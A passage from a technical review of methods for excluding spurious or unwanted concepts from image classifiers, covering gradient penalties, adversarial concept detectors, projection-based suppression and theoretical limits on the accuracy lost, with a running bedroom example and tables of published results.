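where v is the concept direction in one layer and ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to that layer's activations. The cosine is 1 or −1 when adding the concept changes the loss as fast as any change of the same size could, and 0 when adding a little of the concept leaves the loss unchanged. The absolute value stops training from simply reversing the bias. Minimising 1 − L_C instead makes the network more sensitive to a desired concept.

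When two concepts share a direction, using this penalty to exclude one distorts the network's use of the other. In the layer with one bedclothes filter and one lamp filter, the bed direction runs three units along the bedclothes axis for every two along the lamp axis. If the network recognises bedrooms only by their lamps, the gradient points straight along the lamp axis. Its cosine with the bed direction is 2/√13, so the penalty is 0.55 even though the network does not use the bedclothes filter. If bedclothes instead lower the loss by two units and lamps raise it by three, the gradient is (−2, 3), which is perpendicular to the bed direction, and the penalty is zero. The network can therefore keep bedclothes as evidence for a bedroom if it treats lamps as evidence against one.

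Gupta and colleagues found that the plain penalty was not enough when they tested it on ColorMNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which each digit has its own colour during training. The colours are reversed in the test images, so a network that learned colours instead of shapes gets almost everything wrong. With the direction taken from the biased network, the penalty brought accuracy to 9.96%, about what random guessing among ten digits would give. They traced part of the problem to that network's direction for "red", which did not separate redness from the shape of a zero because every zero in the training data was red.

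Two additions helped the method. The first takes the direction from a large teacher network trained on varied images and translates it into the smaller network's layer with a simple learned mapping. The second replaces the final loss in the formula with the average squared distance between an image's activations and several typical activation patterns for its class, which lets the penalty work on an intermediate layer. The table shows the percentage of test images classified correctly with this method, ordinary training and earlier penalties. For the last column, the researchers also added a penalty on individual images.

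| Dataset | Excluded concept | Ordinary training | Right for the Right Reasons | CDEP | Concept Distillation | With added penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColorMNIST | Colour of the digit | 0.1 | 0.1 | 31.0 | 41.8 | 50.9 |
| TextureMNIST | Texture of the digit | 11.2 | 11.4 | 10.2 | 48.8 | 56.6 |
| DecoyMNIST | Grey patch at the edge | 52.8 | 99.0 | 97.2 | 98.6 | 99.0 |

All the penalties worked for the grey patch, and Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the patch being separate from the digit. Colour and texture cover the same pixels as the shape that the network needs, and for these concepts even the best version misclassified nearly half the digits. The shapes were no harder to recognise than in ordinary digits, so the remaining errors come from incomplete exclusion or from damage to the shape features. Accuracy therefore depends on how easily the concept can be separated from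 the useful evidence, as well as on whether that evidence exists.

The gain was smaller on real photographs. The researchers trained a gender classifier on faces in which the women were young and the men old, and excluded age from what it learned. Accuracy on old women and young men rose from 56.9% to 63%. The best rival method reached 61.3%, and the 1.7-point gap is smaller than that method's variation between runs.

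Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, use a closely related penalty, called RR-ClArC:

L_RR = (∇f · h)²

Here ∇f is the gradient of the class score with respect to the layer's activations, and h is the concept direction. Unlike the cosine, this product also shrinks when the network becomes less sensitive to everything in the layer. The layers below h stay frozen during fine-tuning, because changing them would make h stop pointing at the concept.

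Dreyer and colleagues also find h differently. Noise in the activations can tilt the boundary that a linear classifier draws, so they use the direction from the average activations without the concept to the average with it. To check this direction, they inserted a concept into images and recorded how the activations of a VGG-16 network changed. The average change had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with their direction and below 0.6 with the directions from linear classifiers.

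The accuracy tests covered three convolutional networks and four datasets. In three of the datasets, the researchers had added a concept to training images of one class: extra brightness in hand X-rays, a hidden pattern in photographs of skin lesions, and a timestamp in ImageNet photographs of a fish, the tench. The fourth, a collection of celebrity faces called CelebA, needed no added concept because people with visible collars were already rarely blond. The table gives accuracies in per cent, averaged over the three networks. Where a concept was added, the "clean" test images lack it, and the other test set has it in every image, so it no longer indicates a class.

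| Dataset | Clean images, before → after RR-ClArC | With the concept, ordinary network | With the concept, Right for the Right Reasons | With the concept, RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 77.4 → 75.8 | 46.8 | 49.1 | 74.1 |
| Skin lesions | 80.7 → 77.2 | 51.5 | 57.5 | 67.9 |
| ImageNet | 69.8 → 69.6 | 49.9 | 55.9 | 65.8 |
| CelebA | 95.7 → 93.8 | 66.5 | 80.5 | 81.8 |

Excluding the concept raised accuracy by an average of 18.7 points on images where it misled the network, and lowered accuracy by an average of 1.8 points on clean images, where the largest drop was 5.5. Clean accuracy fell in ten of the twelve combinations of network and dataset and stayed the same in the other two. Dreyer and colleagues expected some loss, because useful concepts can share part of the excluded direction. They add that clean accuracy could in principle rise if the network found a better strategy,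 but this did not happen in their experiments.

Delzer and Bender independently tested RR-ClArC under harder conditions, with 800 training images in most datasets. Averaged over the combinations of class and concept, accuracy rose in eight of nine tests, by between 1.8 and 28.5 percentage points. In the ninth, which used another selection of the hospital images, it fell from 75.4% to 75.1%. The smallest gains came when they excluded gender from a blond-hair classifier. Gender is a more complex concept than a watermark or a background colour, and the ordinary network had relied on it less.

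Those tests used correct labels for the spurious concept. With labels from an automatic clustering method, accuracy on images of ovarian follicles fell below that of the uncorrected network, from 72.5% to 68.8%, and in four of the nine tests the clustering produced no usable labels. Tuning was also unreliable because the validation sets in most tests held only two images of each rare combination, so a single image could move the average by 12.5 points. The most consistent method in the comparison generates copies of the training images with only the spurious concept changed and adds them to the training set, instead of penalizing gradients.

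### What a concept direction contains

All of these penalties along a direction assume that the direction represents the excluded concept and little else. *Probing the Probes* (2025) casts doubt on this. It compared ordinary concept directions with directions fitted without any examples of the concept, which could rely only on things that tend to accompany it. The directions fitted without examples detected the concept almost as well as the ordinary ones. A direction for "car" also responded to vegetation and road. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) attributes such overlap to correlations in the training images, such as the one between beds and lamps.

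The same overlap can mislead a user who checks which concepts a network relies on. In *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement*, Gupta and Narayanan (2024) describe an example in which vertical lines are red and horizontal lines are green. A network can learn to recognise the lines and still score as highly sensitive to colour. A user who then excluded colour would be penalising the network's use of line orientation.

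Delzer and Bender note that the images with and without the concept usually have to come from the same class, because otherwise the direction also picks up the class. A direction that captures only beds would thus need bedrooms without a visible bed, and only 12% of the bedrooms in Greene's collection lack one. If the user compares bedrooms with kitchens and bathrooms instead, the direction will also pick up nightstands, pillows and lamps, which the network would need as clues once beds are excluded.

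### Training against concept detectors

Another approach trains the network against a classifier that tries to detect the concept. In the usual version the two take turns. The detector learns to tell from the activations whether an image contains the concept, and the network then learns to classify images while making the detector fail. Klochkov, Ton and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Concept Removal*, change both the detector and the penalty. Their detector is linear, and it learns from a separate set of images with and without the concept, so the training images need no concept labels. For one layer, its weights are

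v* = argmin_v [ (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(σ(v · hᵢ), yᵢ) + (λ/2)‖v‖² ]

where hᵢ is the layer's activations on image i, yᵢ is 1 if the image shows the concept and 0 if not, σ turns the weighted sum into a probability, and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss. The last term keeps the weights small unless larger ones improve detection. The network then trains on its ordinary loss plus a multiple of ‖v*‖², added up over several layers. If the activations carry no linear trace of the concept, the best detector has weights of zero and the penalty disappears.

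Suppose a single filter's activity is 1 on images with a bed and −1 on images without, and λ is 0.1. The best weight is about 1.6, and the penalty about 2.7. If the filter's activity is zero on all images, the weight and the penalty are zero. But if the network just divides the original activity by ten, the weight drops to about 0.5 and the penalty to 0.24, although the filter still separates the images perfectly. To prevent this, Klochkov and colleagues add a step that rescales the activations to a standard spread.

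Klochkov and colleagues first tested which layers need a detector, using digits on a striped background. The angle of the stripes indicated the digit during training, and the test images had no stripes. With a detector only on the last layer before the output, two small networks reached up to 98% accuracy and a third only 84%. The third had a wide middle layer followed by much narrower ones. Adding a detector to the wide layer raised that network's accuracy to about 98%. Klochkov and colleagues suggest that the narrowing mixes the stripes with other features, so that removing the stripes later also removes useful information. They recommend detectors on most layers that come just before such a narrowing.

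Deep Concept Removal then compares its method with three others. Just Train Twice trains a network once, then trains again with more weight on the images it got wrong. Group DRO requires a label for every combination of class and concept, and concentrates on the combinations with the highest loss. The table shows each method's accuracy, in per cent, on the combination it handled worst. The figures for Deep Concept Removal are averages over five runs.

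| Method | Blond hair (excluding gender) | Waterbirds or landbirds (excluding background) | Digits (excluding colour) | Digits (excluding stripes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.7 | 85.5 | 0.2 | 93.0 |
| Just Train Twice | 81.1 | 86.0 | 71.5 | 91.1 |
| Deep Concept Removal | 83.9 | 68.2 | 57.4 | 96.5 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 72.7 | 96.0 |

Exclusion raised the worst accuracy on three datasets and lowered it by 17 points on the birds. Group DRO reached at least 87% on every combination of bird and background, including waterbirds on land, so the birds themselves provide enough evidence to replace the background. The loss therefore looks like unintended damage from the exclusion method. Klochkov and colleagues suspect that low-level features, such as the look of water or forest, are too deeply embedded in the network to remove cleanly. Their result for coloured digits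 had a spread of 17 points between runs.

The coloured-digit task, which is to tell low digits from high ones, makes the conflict between test sets unusually clear. The experimenters deliberately gave a quarter of the images the wrong label, so a network that uses only shape can match the labels at most 75% of the time. Colour matches the labels 90% of the time in training, so perfectly excluding it must lower accuracy on similar images by 15 points. On images where colour points to the wrong label, excluding it raises accuracy from almost zero to as much as 75%.

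Klochkov and colleagues also looked for effects on other concepts when they excluded gender from a classifier that distinguishes professors from primary school teachers. A linear detector on the last layer could then identify gender no better than by guessing, but could still detect glasses and youth almost as well as before. However, the network's decisions became less sensitive to all three.

### Removing the concepts that cause errors

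CBM-HNMU, a method that Xiong, Dong and colleagues presented in *Intervening in Black Box* at the 2025 computer vision conference ICCV, automatically selects which concepts to exclude by their contribution to the network's mistakes, whereas the user chooses them in the methods above. It begins with the classes that a trained network most often confuses, such as two kinds of flower. A language model supplies short descriptions of what flowers look like, and CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, scores how well each description fits the parts of the image that the network relies on. The method then trains a simple weighted sum of these scores to imitate the network's output for the confused classes.

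The weights show how each concept contributes to errors on a set of validation images. One measure adds up how much a concept lowers the score of the correct class, and another adds up how much it raises the score of a wrong one. For each confused class, the method sets the weights of the worst concepts to zero. It then fine-tunes the original network to match the corrected sum on the confused classes and its earlier output on the others.

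For example, one network mistook sword lilies for bougainvilleas because a description of the flower's centre fitted both. After the correction, it relied less on the centre and more on the petals, and classified the example correctly.

These gains are on ordinary test images, with the usual correlations intact. Accuracy rose on all the datasets tested, which covered everyday objects, flowers, birds and aircraft. The largest gain was from 80.9% to 83.6%, and the average for each network was about one point. This supports the claim that exclusion can help even without a change in the images, but the support is weaker because accuracy also rose when Xiong and colleagues removed random concepts instead of harmful ones. Over the six comparisons they report, random removal produced about 42% of the gain from removing harmful concepts. Part of the improvement must therefore come from something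 other than the choice of concepts, perhaps fine-tuning on validation images, which the original network had not trained on.

The selection also makes the method less likely to remove an essential concept. A bed raises the score of the correct class in most bedrooms, so it would rank low on the first measure. It could still rank high on the second if beds often caused the network to misclassify other rooms as bedrooms.

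*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) describes a method that lets the user choose which concepts to exclude. It applies to concept bottleneck models, which first score an image for a list of named concepts and then classify it from those scores. For a bird classifier, a user might mark "beach" and "grass" as undesired. The method records how strongly each marked concept registers in every training image and uses these records as extra labels when it retrains the model.

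### How far the results apply to beds

In most of these experiments, the excluded concept was inessential by design. The experimenters added a colour, a watermark or a set of stripes to a task that a network could already solve, so the original evidence remained in the image when the network ignored the addition. The high accuracies after exclusion show that training can redirect a network towards other evidence in the image, but a bedroom photograph may not contain enough evidence without the bed.

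One test by Dreyer and colleagues is closer to the problem of beds. The timestamp was a spurious clue for the tench, but ImageNet also has classes such as "digital clock", for which displayed digits are real evidence. The researchers selected the classes whose scores rose most when they added a timestamp. When they reduced the network's sensitivity to timestamps for all classes, accuracy on clean images of these related classes fell markedly. There was no such drop when they applied the penalty only to the tench. Excluding timestamps was thus harmless for the tench but reduced accuracy for other classes, depending on what else identified them.

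If excluding a concept lowers accuracy by *a* points on images where the concept is a good clue and raises it by *b* points on images where the concept misleads, it raises overall accuracy when the misleading images make up more than *a*/(*a* + *b*) of the total. With the averages from Dreyer and colleagues' experiments, 1.8 and 18.7, the threshold is about 9%. Excluding beds could lower accuracy much more, since the vision transformer rules described earlier would lose about 33 points if nothing replaced the bed. With the same gain of 18.7 points on misleading images, excluding beds would then raise overall accuracy only if they misled the network in more than about 64% of the photographs.

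No one has measured either number for beds. Padalkar and colleagues suggested that the lost accuracy might return on images from another source. They have not tested this, but it is consistent with the experiments on colours and timestamps. A test for bedrooms would need a network trained without using beds, images of homes where the bed is out of view, and images of hospital wards or furniture shops where beds are visible.

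## Why excluding an essential concept costs accuracy

Padalkar and colleagues warned that a network might find nothing to replace the bed, but they did not estimate the loss in accuracy. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, distinguish three reasons why removing a feature can lower accuracy. The remaining features may be too weak to identify the class, the removal may damage them, or training without the concept may produce a network that uses them less effectively even though they are strong and intact.

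These causes have different remedies. More training photographs can help when training has reached a poor solution, and a more careful method can avoid some of the damage. Neither helps if the rest of the image doesn't show which room it is.

### When the remaining features are too weak

In an example with invented numbers, a classifier has to distinguish bedrooms from bathrooms, which are equally common. Beds appear in 95% of the bedrooms and 5% of the bathrooms, perhaps because some photographs show the next room through an open door. Lamps appear in 60% of the bedrooms and 30% of the bathrooms. Within each kind of room, beds and lamps occur independently, so a bedroom with a bed is as likely to contain a lamp as a bedroom without a bed.

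A classifier that predicts "bedroom" whenever it detects a bed is right 95% of the time. Detecting lamps as well doesn't improve its accuracy, because a lamp's presence or absence never changes the prediction. A photograph with a bed is 19 times as likely to show a bedroom as a bathroom, while a lamp only doubles the odds of a bedroom and a missing lamp cuts them by less than half.

Without beds, the best rule is to answer "bedroom" when there is a lamp. This is right for 60% of bedrooms and 70% of bathrooms, or 65% overall. Excluding beds lowers accuracy by 30 points, and no training method can recover those points, because no rule that uses only lamps does better. The coloured-digit task that Klochkov and colleagues used had a built-in loss of accuracy of the same kind.

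But weak clues can add up. If the photographs offered five clues like the lamp, all independent within each kind of room, the best rule would be right 76% of the time, and with ten clues, 84% of the time. Real clues would add less because they overlap. A lamp often stands on a nightstand, for example, so detecting both helps the classifier little more than detecting one.

### When removal damages the remaining features

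The 65% figure assumes that the classifier may use lamps freely. A stricter request would forbid this, because lamps are correlated with beds. In the example, 58.5% of the photographs with a bed contain a lamp, compared with 31.5% of those without a bed, because both are more common in bedrooms. A classifier that relies on lamps therefore answers "bedroom" more often when there is a bed, even if it can't detect beds.

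Suppose the user requires the answers to be statistically independent of beds, so that "bedroom" is equally frequent with and without them. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved a lower limit on the errors that result. They were concerned with decisions about people that should not depend on an attribute such as gender, but the proof holds for any concept that is either present or absent. Applied to beds, the limit is

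e₁ + e₀ ≥ |b₁ − b₀|

where e₁ is the error rate on photographs with a bed and e₀ the error rate on those without. The shares of bedrooms in the two groups are b₁ and b₀.

To see why, let *r* be the share of photographs that the classifier calls bedrooms. Independence means that *r* is the same in both groups. In the group with beds, the true share of bedrooms is b₁, so the classifier must misclassify at least |b₁ − r| of the photographs. In the group without beds, the true share is b₀, so it must misclassify at least |b₀ − r|. The two error rates therefore add up to at least |b₁ − b₀|, whatever the value of *r*.

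In the example, half the photographs contain a bed. Bedrooms make up 95 of every 100 photographs with a bed and 5 of every 100 without one. If the classifier answers "bedroom" for 50 of every 100 photographs in each group, it misses at least 45 bedrooms in the first group and mistakes at least 45 bathrooms for bedrooms in the second. That makes at least 90 errors in 200 photographs, so accuracy is at most 55%. Any other value of *r* between 5% and 95% gives the same minimum number of errors.

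Most classifiers cannot reach even 55%, because doing so requires recognising every room correctly and then changing some answers to make the two groups match. A classifier that detects only lamps can make the groups match only by ignoring the lamps and guessing, which gives 50% accuracy. One that detects both objects and balances its answers as well as possible reaches about 52%.

Zhao and Gordon also show that partial independence requires a smaller loss of accuracy. If the share of "bedroom" answers may differ between the groups by some amount, the minimum for e₁ + e₀ falls by that amount. The lamp rule gives a difference of 27 points, so its two error rates must add up to at least 63 points and its accuracy can't exceed 68.5%. Its actual accuracy is 65%.

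For a user who wants the network to stop relying on beds, independence within each kind of room is probably a more suitable request than full independence. Bedrooms with and without beds should be equally likely to be classified as "bedroom", and the same should hold for bathrooms with and without beds. A perfect classifier would meet this condition. The lamp rule also meets it, without losing any more accuracy, because lamps and beds are independent within each kind of room in the example. The choice between the two requests therefore makes a difference of at least 10 points of accuracy here.

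Methods such as RR-ClArC penalize sensitivity along a concept direction, which does not require the network to be fully independent of the concept. Training against a concept detector comes closer to requiring full independence.

The limit gives both groups equal weight, which matters when the concept is rare. If beds appeared in 1% of the photographs, a classifier could be wrong on every photograph with a bed and lose only one percentage point of overall accuracy.

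Zhao and Gordon ran an experiment on census records of about 45,000 American adults. One network predicted whether each person earned at least $50,000 a year, and a second predicted the person's gender from the first network's last hidden layer. In the data, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earned that much, so if the income predictions were fully independent of gender, the error rates for men and women would have to add up to at least 19.7 points. With the strongest penalty on gender information in that layer, the gap between the percentages of men and women predicted to be high earners fell from 18.9 points to 2.8, and the overall error rose from 15.7% to 20.1%.

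The theorem doesn't account for this increase. Before the researchers applied any penalty, the two error rates already added up to 27.5 points, which is more than the minimum for full independence. A weaker penalty brought the difference between men and women down to 3.2 points, with an overall error of only 16.6%. The strongest penalty added another 3.5 points of error and made the network almost no more independent, so it probably damaged features that the network could have kept.

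### Limits on perfect erasure

A related question is how much other information a layer can keep once it contains none about the excluded concept. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives the limit as

I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | A)

where X is the original activation pattern, Z the pattern after erasure and A the concept. The left side is the information that Z retains about X, and the right side is the information in X that remains unknown to someone who already knows A.

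Suppose a layer has four equally common patterns: bed and lamp, bed only, lamp only, and neither. Identifying a pattern takes two bits of information, one of which is whether there is a bed. The best way to erase that bit is to merge the two patterns with lamps into one and the two without lamps into another. This keeps the other bit, whether there is a lamp, which is the most that any erasure of the bed information can keep.

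That works because lamps are equally common with and without beds. More generally, the proposed method reaches the limit if the patterns with the concept have the same set of probabilities as the patterns without it, possibly in a different order. In the bedroom example, the probabilities of lamp and no lamp are 58.5% and 41.5% with a bed, but 31.5% and 68.5% without one. Erasure therefore has to randomise some of the patterns, which destroys more information than the limit requires.

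The result assumes finitely many patterns, none of which occurs both with and without the concept. A photograph of the corner of a duvet, which could belong to a bed or a sofa, might break the second assumption. The paper also measures usefulness by how much information a layer retains, not by accuracy. A layer could retain as much information as the limit allows and still be useless for recognising bedrooms if all of that information were about the colour of the wallpaper.

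Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, derive a limit on damage to related concepts. They study text-to-image models, which generate pictures from written prompts, and ask what happens to donkeys when a model must stop producing horses. Their limit is

γ ≥ κ × (1 − ε) / L

Here γ is the average shift in the model's activations on prompts about other concepts, and ε is the highest probability that any prompt still produces a horse. The overlap κ is the share of the activation region for horses that other concepts also occupy. L describes how quickly the probability of a concept appearing can change as the activations move. If erasure is complete, ε is zero, so any overlap forces some shift.

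The argument depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that the probability of a concept appearing changes smoothly with the activations. The second is that successful erasure moves every activation in the horse region by at least some minimum distance, including those in the part shared with donkeys. The second assumption rules out an edit that moves the activations for horse prompts but not those for nearby donkey prompts. Wang and colleagues checked both assumptions by measurement, the second on six methods for erasing horses.

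They also compared thirteen erasure methods on five concepts. On average, no method both suppressed the target on more than 90% of direct prompts and kept a score above 80 out of 100 for related concepts. With STEREO, the most aggressive method, that score fell to 32 after castles were erased and to 2 after dogs were erased. The estimated overlap was 0.27 for castles and 0.89 for dogs. The larger loss for dogs fits the theory, but the drop to 32 for castles, which have little overlap, suggests that STEREO does much more damage than overlap alone would explain.

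Wang and colleagues did not test classifiers. If the same relation holds for classifiers, removing beds would damage the features for likely substitutes, such as nightstands and pillows, more than the features for sinks.

Editing the training photographs avoids interfering with the activations, but faulty edits can also damage the evidence. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) analyses a procedure in which one program alters a suspected shortcut in each photograph and another checks that the relevant content has survived. If the first program paints out a bed along with the nightstand and the second accepts the result, the network trains on a photograph labelled "bedroom" that lacks the evidence it was supposed to learn.

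For a simple linear model, Alavi calculates how many faulty edits training can tolerate. If a genuine clue matches the label in a share *p* of the photographs, and one remaining shortcut matches it in a share *q*, the proportion of faulty edits must stay below

(p − q) / (2p − 1)

If the genuine clue is right 95% of the time and the shortcut 80% of the time, the limit on faulty edits is about 17%. Above that, the shortcut outweighs the clue whenever the two disagree. The limit can be far lower if the genuine clue and the remaining shortcuts are perfectly reliable in the original training data. In one such simulation, a single faulty edit among 1,000 examples reduced accuracy on the worst group to zero, because the model could fit that example only by relying on the shortcuts.

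### When removal changes the solution that training prefers

Khani and Liang's main result is that removing a feature can reduce accuracy even when the remaining features are sufficient and undamaged. Large networks usually have more adjustable weights than training examples, so many different settings of the weights fit the examples perfectly. Gradient descent is the usual training procedure, and in linear regression it tends towards the setting with the smallest sum of squared weights. Removing a feature can change which setting that is.

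They illustrate this with a single training example. The quantity to predict is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are genuine features. A spurious feature, s = z₁ + αz₂, adds no information because z₁ and z₂ determine it. The training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s = 1 and y = 2.

The "core model" can use only z₁ and z₂. The smallest weights that fit the example are 2 for z₁ and 0 for z₂, and their squares add up to 4. The "full model" can also use s. It can fit the example with a weight of 1 on z₁ and 1 on s. The squares of these weights add up to only 2, so training selects this solution. Its prediction is z₁ + s, which equals 2z₁ + αz₂.

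The two models therefore differ in how they treat z₂, about which the training example gave no information. The correct weight is 2. The core model uses 0, and the full model in effect uses α. Removing s increases the error if

|α − 2| < 2

that is, if α lies between 0 and 4. If α is 2, the full model is exactly right. On a test case with z₁ = z₂ = 1, it predicts the correct value of 4, while the core model predicts 2. If α is −1, the full model predicts 1, so removing s brings the prediction closer to the truth.

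For example, z₁ could represent bedding, z₂ nightstands and s the bed. The training photographs contain no nightstands, so a model without the bed feature learns nothing about them. A model with the bed feature still responds to rooms with nightstands if that feature tends to be stronger in those rooms.

Khani and Liang extend the example to show how removal can help some groups and harm others. They add a third feature, z₃, so that y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃ and s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃. After training on one example that contains only z₁, the full model gives z₂ the correct weight of 2 but gives z₃ a weight of −2 instead of 2. The core model gives both a weight of zero. Removing s therefore increases the error on images that differ mainly in z₂ and reduces it on images that differ mainly in z₃.

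Their Proposition 1 gives the general condition for linear regression without noise. Removing the spurious feature increases the error if two things are true. First, the feature and the target are related in the same direction in the variation that training covered and in the variation it did not, with each kind of uncovered variation weighted by how common it is in the test images. Second, the full model's weight on the feature is less than twice the weight that would best predict the uncovered part of the target.

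A user therefore can't predict the effect of excluding a concept from how often it occurs with a class. Khani and Liang prove that, except in special cases, for the same relation between concept and class, removing the concept can improve accuracy on some test data and reduce it on other test data. This is true even if the concept is equally common in every class, or if the concept and the class depend on separate features.

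They then tested the idea on three classification tasks. The first was to identify the left-hand digit in a pair, where the right-hand digit was the same 90% of the time. The second was to recognise whether celebrities in CelebA photographs were wearing lipstick, with earrings as the spurious feature. The third was to detect toxic comments, with words such as "gay" and "black" as the spurious features. They used small two-layer networks with 1,000 labelled examples for the images, and logistic regression with 500 for the comments. The table shows the percentage classified correctly, averaged over 50 runs.

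| Task and group | Share of test set | Full model | Core model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit pairs, all | 100 | 92.7 | 92.1 |
| Same digit twice | 90 | 96.6 | 94.8 |
| Different digits | 10 | 53.4 | 64.1 |
| Lipstick, all | 100 | 83.5 | 82.5 |
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0 | 85.4 | 82.0 |
| Earrings only | 3.4 | 33.3 | 59.1 |
| Lipstick only | 28.8 | 79.6 | 85.2 |
| Both | 15.8 | 95.0 | 84.1 |
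| Toxic comments, all | 100 | 90.1 | 89.0 |

Overall accuracy fell by about one point or less in each task, but it changed much more within some subgroups. Accuracy rose by almost 26 points on people with earrings and no lipstick, and fell by 11 on people with both. It fell by 40 points on toxic comments containing the word "gay" and rose by 19 on harmless comments containing that word.

In the image tasks, however, the researchers gave the full model the spurious feature as a separate input, such as a label for earrings, and withheld only that input from the core model. The photographs still showed the earrings, so the visual concept was not excluded. These results therefore give little evidence of how much accuracy a network would lose if it could not use earrings at all. The comments are closer to concept exclusion because the researchers replaced the words themselves. But some comments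 were toxic only because of the replaced word, so part of the accuracy loss came from the weak evidence that remained.

The digit experiment suggests that adding training data can help distinguish the causes. As Khani and Liang added training examples, the difference between the two models shrank, because the examples covered more of the variation that the core model had been estimating without data. Robust self-training, which uses unlabelled images, also recovered much of the lost accuracy on digits and lipstick. A loss caused by weak evidence would persist however many photographs the network trained on.

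### Heavier reliance on other shortcuts

When a network loses one spurious feature, it may rely more on the others. Khani and Liang show this with a training example in which one genuine feature and two spurious ones all equal 1, and the target is 2. The smallest weights that fit are 2/3 on each feature. Removing one spurious feature raises the other two weights to 1, which makes the model 50% more sensitive to the remaining spurious feature.

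They found a small effect of this kind in the lipstick task. When they removed hair colour from a model that had both hair colour and earrings as extra inputs, ordinary accuracy fell from 83.9% to 83.5%. To measure reliance on earrings, they also counted an image as correct only if the model gave the right answer whatever the value of the earrings label. This accuracy fell from 68.5% to 66.7%. For people with earrings and no lipstick, the group where the earrings input misled the model most, it fell from 37.0% to 33.3%.

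In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) built a dataset called UrbanCars, in which the task is to tell city cars such as sedans from country vehicles such as trucks. Each picture also has a background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, and each of these matches the type of car in 95% of the training images. They measured how far accuracy fell when only the background was misleading, when only the object was, and when both were. They report that many methods for reducing reliance on one of these shortcuts increased reliance on the other.

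Li and colleagues' evidence from ordinary photographs is less clear. In ImageNet, many training images of cardboard boxes carry a watermark with Chinese characters. Adding a similar watermark to every test image reduced the overall accuracy of a standard network, ResNet-50, by 26.7 points but raised its accuracy on cardboard boxes by 40 points. They also tested a version trained on images with altered textures to discourage reliance on texture. Its gain on boxes was larger, at 52 points, which suggests heavier reliance on the watermark, but its overall loss was smaller, at 17.3 points, which suggests lighter reliance.

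Accuracy on images with a misleading shortcut can drop even if the network relies on that shortcut no more than before. Alavi shows that this can happen when the network loses another shortcut that had been correcting the first one's errors. Suppose a nightstand contributes 2 points of evidence towards the right answer, a bed contributes 3, and the floor contributes 4. In a bedroom with a tiled floor, the floor counts against the right answer, so the total is 2 + 3 − 4 = 1 and the classifier is right. Without the bed's contribution, the total is −2 and the classifier is wrong, although the floor counts for as much as before.

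In Alavi's linear model, excluding a shortcut causes a new error in this way if the total was positive but no larger than the shortcut's contribution. But excluding a shortcut never lowers accuracy on the worst combination. If both the bed and the floor were misleading, the total would be −5 with the bed and −2 without it, so the classifier would be wrong either way. The classifier gets every combination right once the genuine evidence exceeds the combined evidence from all the remaining shortcuts.

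These results assume that the shortcuts are independent within each class and that exclusion leaves the genuine evidence intact. When Alavi fitted the same kind of model to simulated data, accuracy changed in the direction the theory predicted in 99.4% of 19,200 cases. This agreement confirms the mathematics more than its relevance to real networks. When the edits covered only half the training examples, 35% of the predicted new errors occurred.

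### What the theory leaves open

These results bound the loss only if we already know what other clues the images contain. In the bedroom example, the best accuracy without beds is 65% because lamps are the only other clue. If the example also had nightstands at the rates that Greene counted, in 62% of bedrooms and no bathrooms, a classifier could answer "bedroom" when it detected one and "bathroom" otherwise, and would be right 81% of the time. Excluding beds would then lower accuracy by 14 points instead of 30, even though beds would be as common in each room as before. If every bedroom had a wardrobe and no bathroom did, excluding beds would not lower accuracy at all.

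Zhao and Gordon's limit requires only the frequencies of beds and bedrooms, but it applies only when full independence is required. It gives no minimum loss of accuracy for a network that just stops using beds. Proposition 1 has the opposite problem. Its conditions depend on variation that the training photographs did not cover, so counting objects in those photographs cannot show whether the conditions hold.

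## Limiting the exclusion to where the concept misleads

Exclusion lowers accuracy partly because it removes too much. Excluding beds may also stop a network from using lamps and nightstands, or from using the bed in photographs where it did no harm. Several research groups have tried to avoid this by narrowing the exclusion. Some suppress the concept only in images where it is likely to mislead the network, and others adjust what they remove so that useful features survive. Most of these methods edit a network that has finished training, which takes little compute but gives the network little chance to learn a substitute for what it loses.

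### Suppression by projection

P-ClArC, which Anders and colleagues introduced in 2022, changes the activations of one layer while the network classifies an image. Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive Model Correction*, give the formula as

h(a) = a − v [v · (a − z)]

where a is the image's activations, v is the concept direction scaled to length 1, and z is the average activations of images without the concept. The term in square brackets measures how much further the image lies along the concept direction than an average image without the concept. P-ClArC subtracts that difference.

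In the earlier example of a layer with one bedclothes filter and one lamp filter, P-ClArC moves a typical photograph with a bed from (4, 3) to (1, 1), the average for photographs without a bed. But it also moves the lamp-filled hotel lobby from (1, 4) to about (−0.4, 3.1), which removes almost a quarter of its lamp activity.

If a class score is a weighted sum of the activations, with weights w, suppression changes the score by

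−(w · v) [v · (a − z)]

The score therefore stays the same if the class doesn't use the direction v, or if the image lies no further along v than the average image without the concept.

P-ClArC assumes that adding the concept to an image increases the activations along v, and that all other concepts lie in directions perpendicular to v. If the second assumption held, images without the concept would all have the same value along v, and suppression would leave them unchanged.

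Bareeva and colleagues tested this on FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds with different beaks, eyes, feet, tails and wings. They trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish two classes of bird, after adding a green box to a third of the class 0 training images and relabelling those images as class 1. The network learned to predict class 1 whenever it detected the box. Images without the box still varied considerably along the box direction, and class 1 birds scored especially high on it. Suppressing that direction therefore also removed evidence for class 1.

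A similar overlap appeared in ISIC2019, a collection of about 25,000 photographs of skin lesions. Some photographs contain a bright reflection from the lamp, and these reflections tend to accompany one diagnosis. Pale skin and white patches, which may matter for the diagnosis, also activated the reflection direction. In another test with birds, the cosine similarity between the direction for an added object and the average direction of a class reached 0.90.

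### Suppression under chosen conditions

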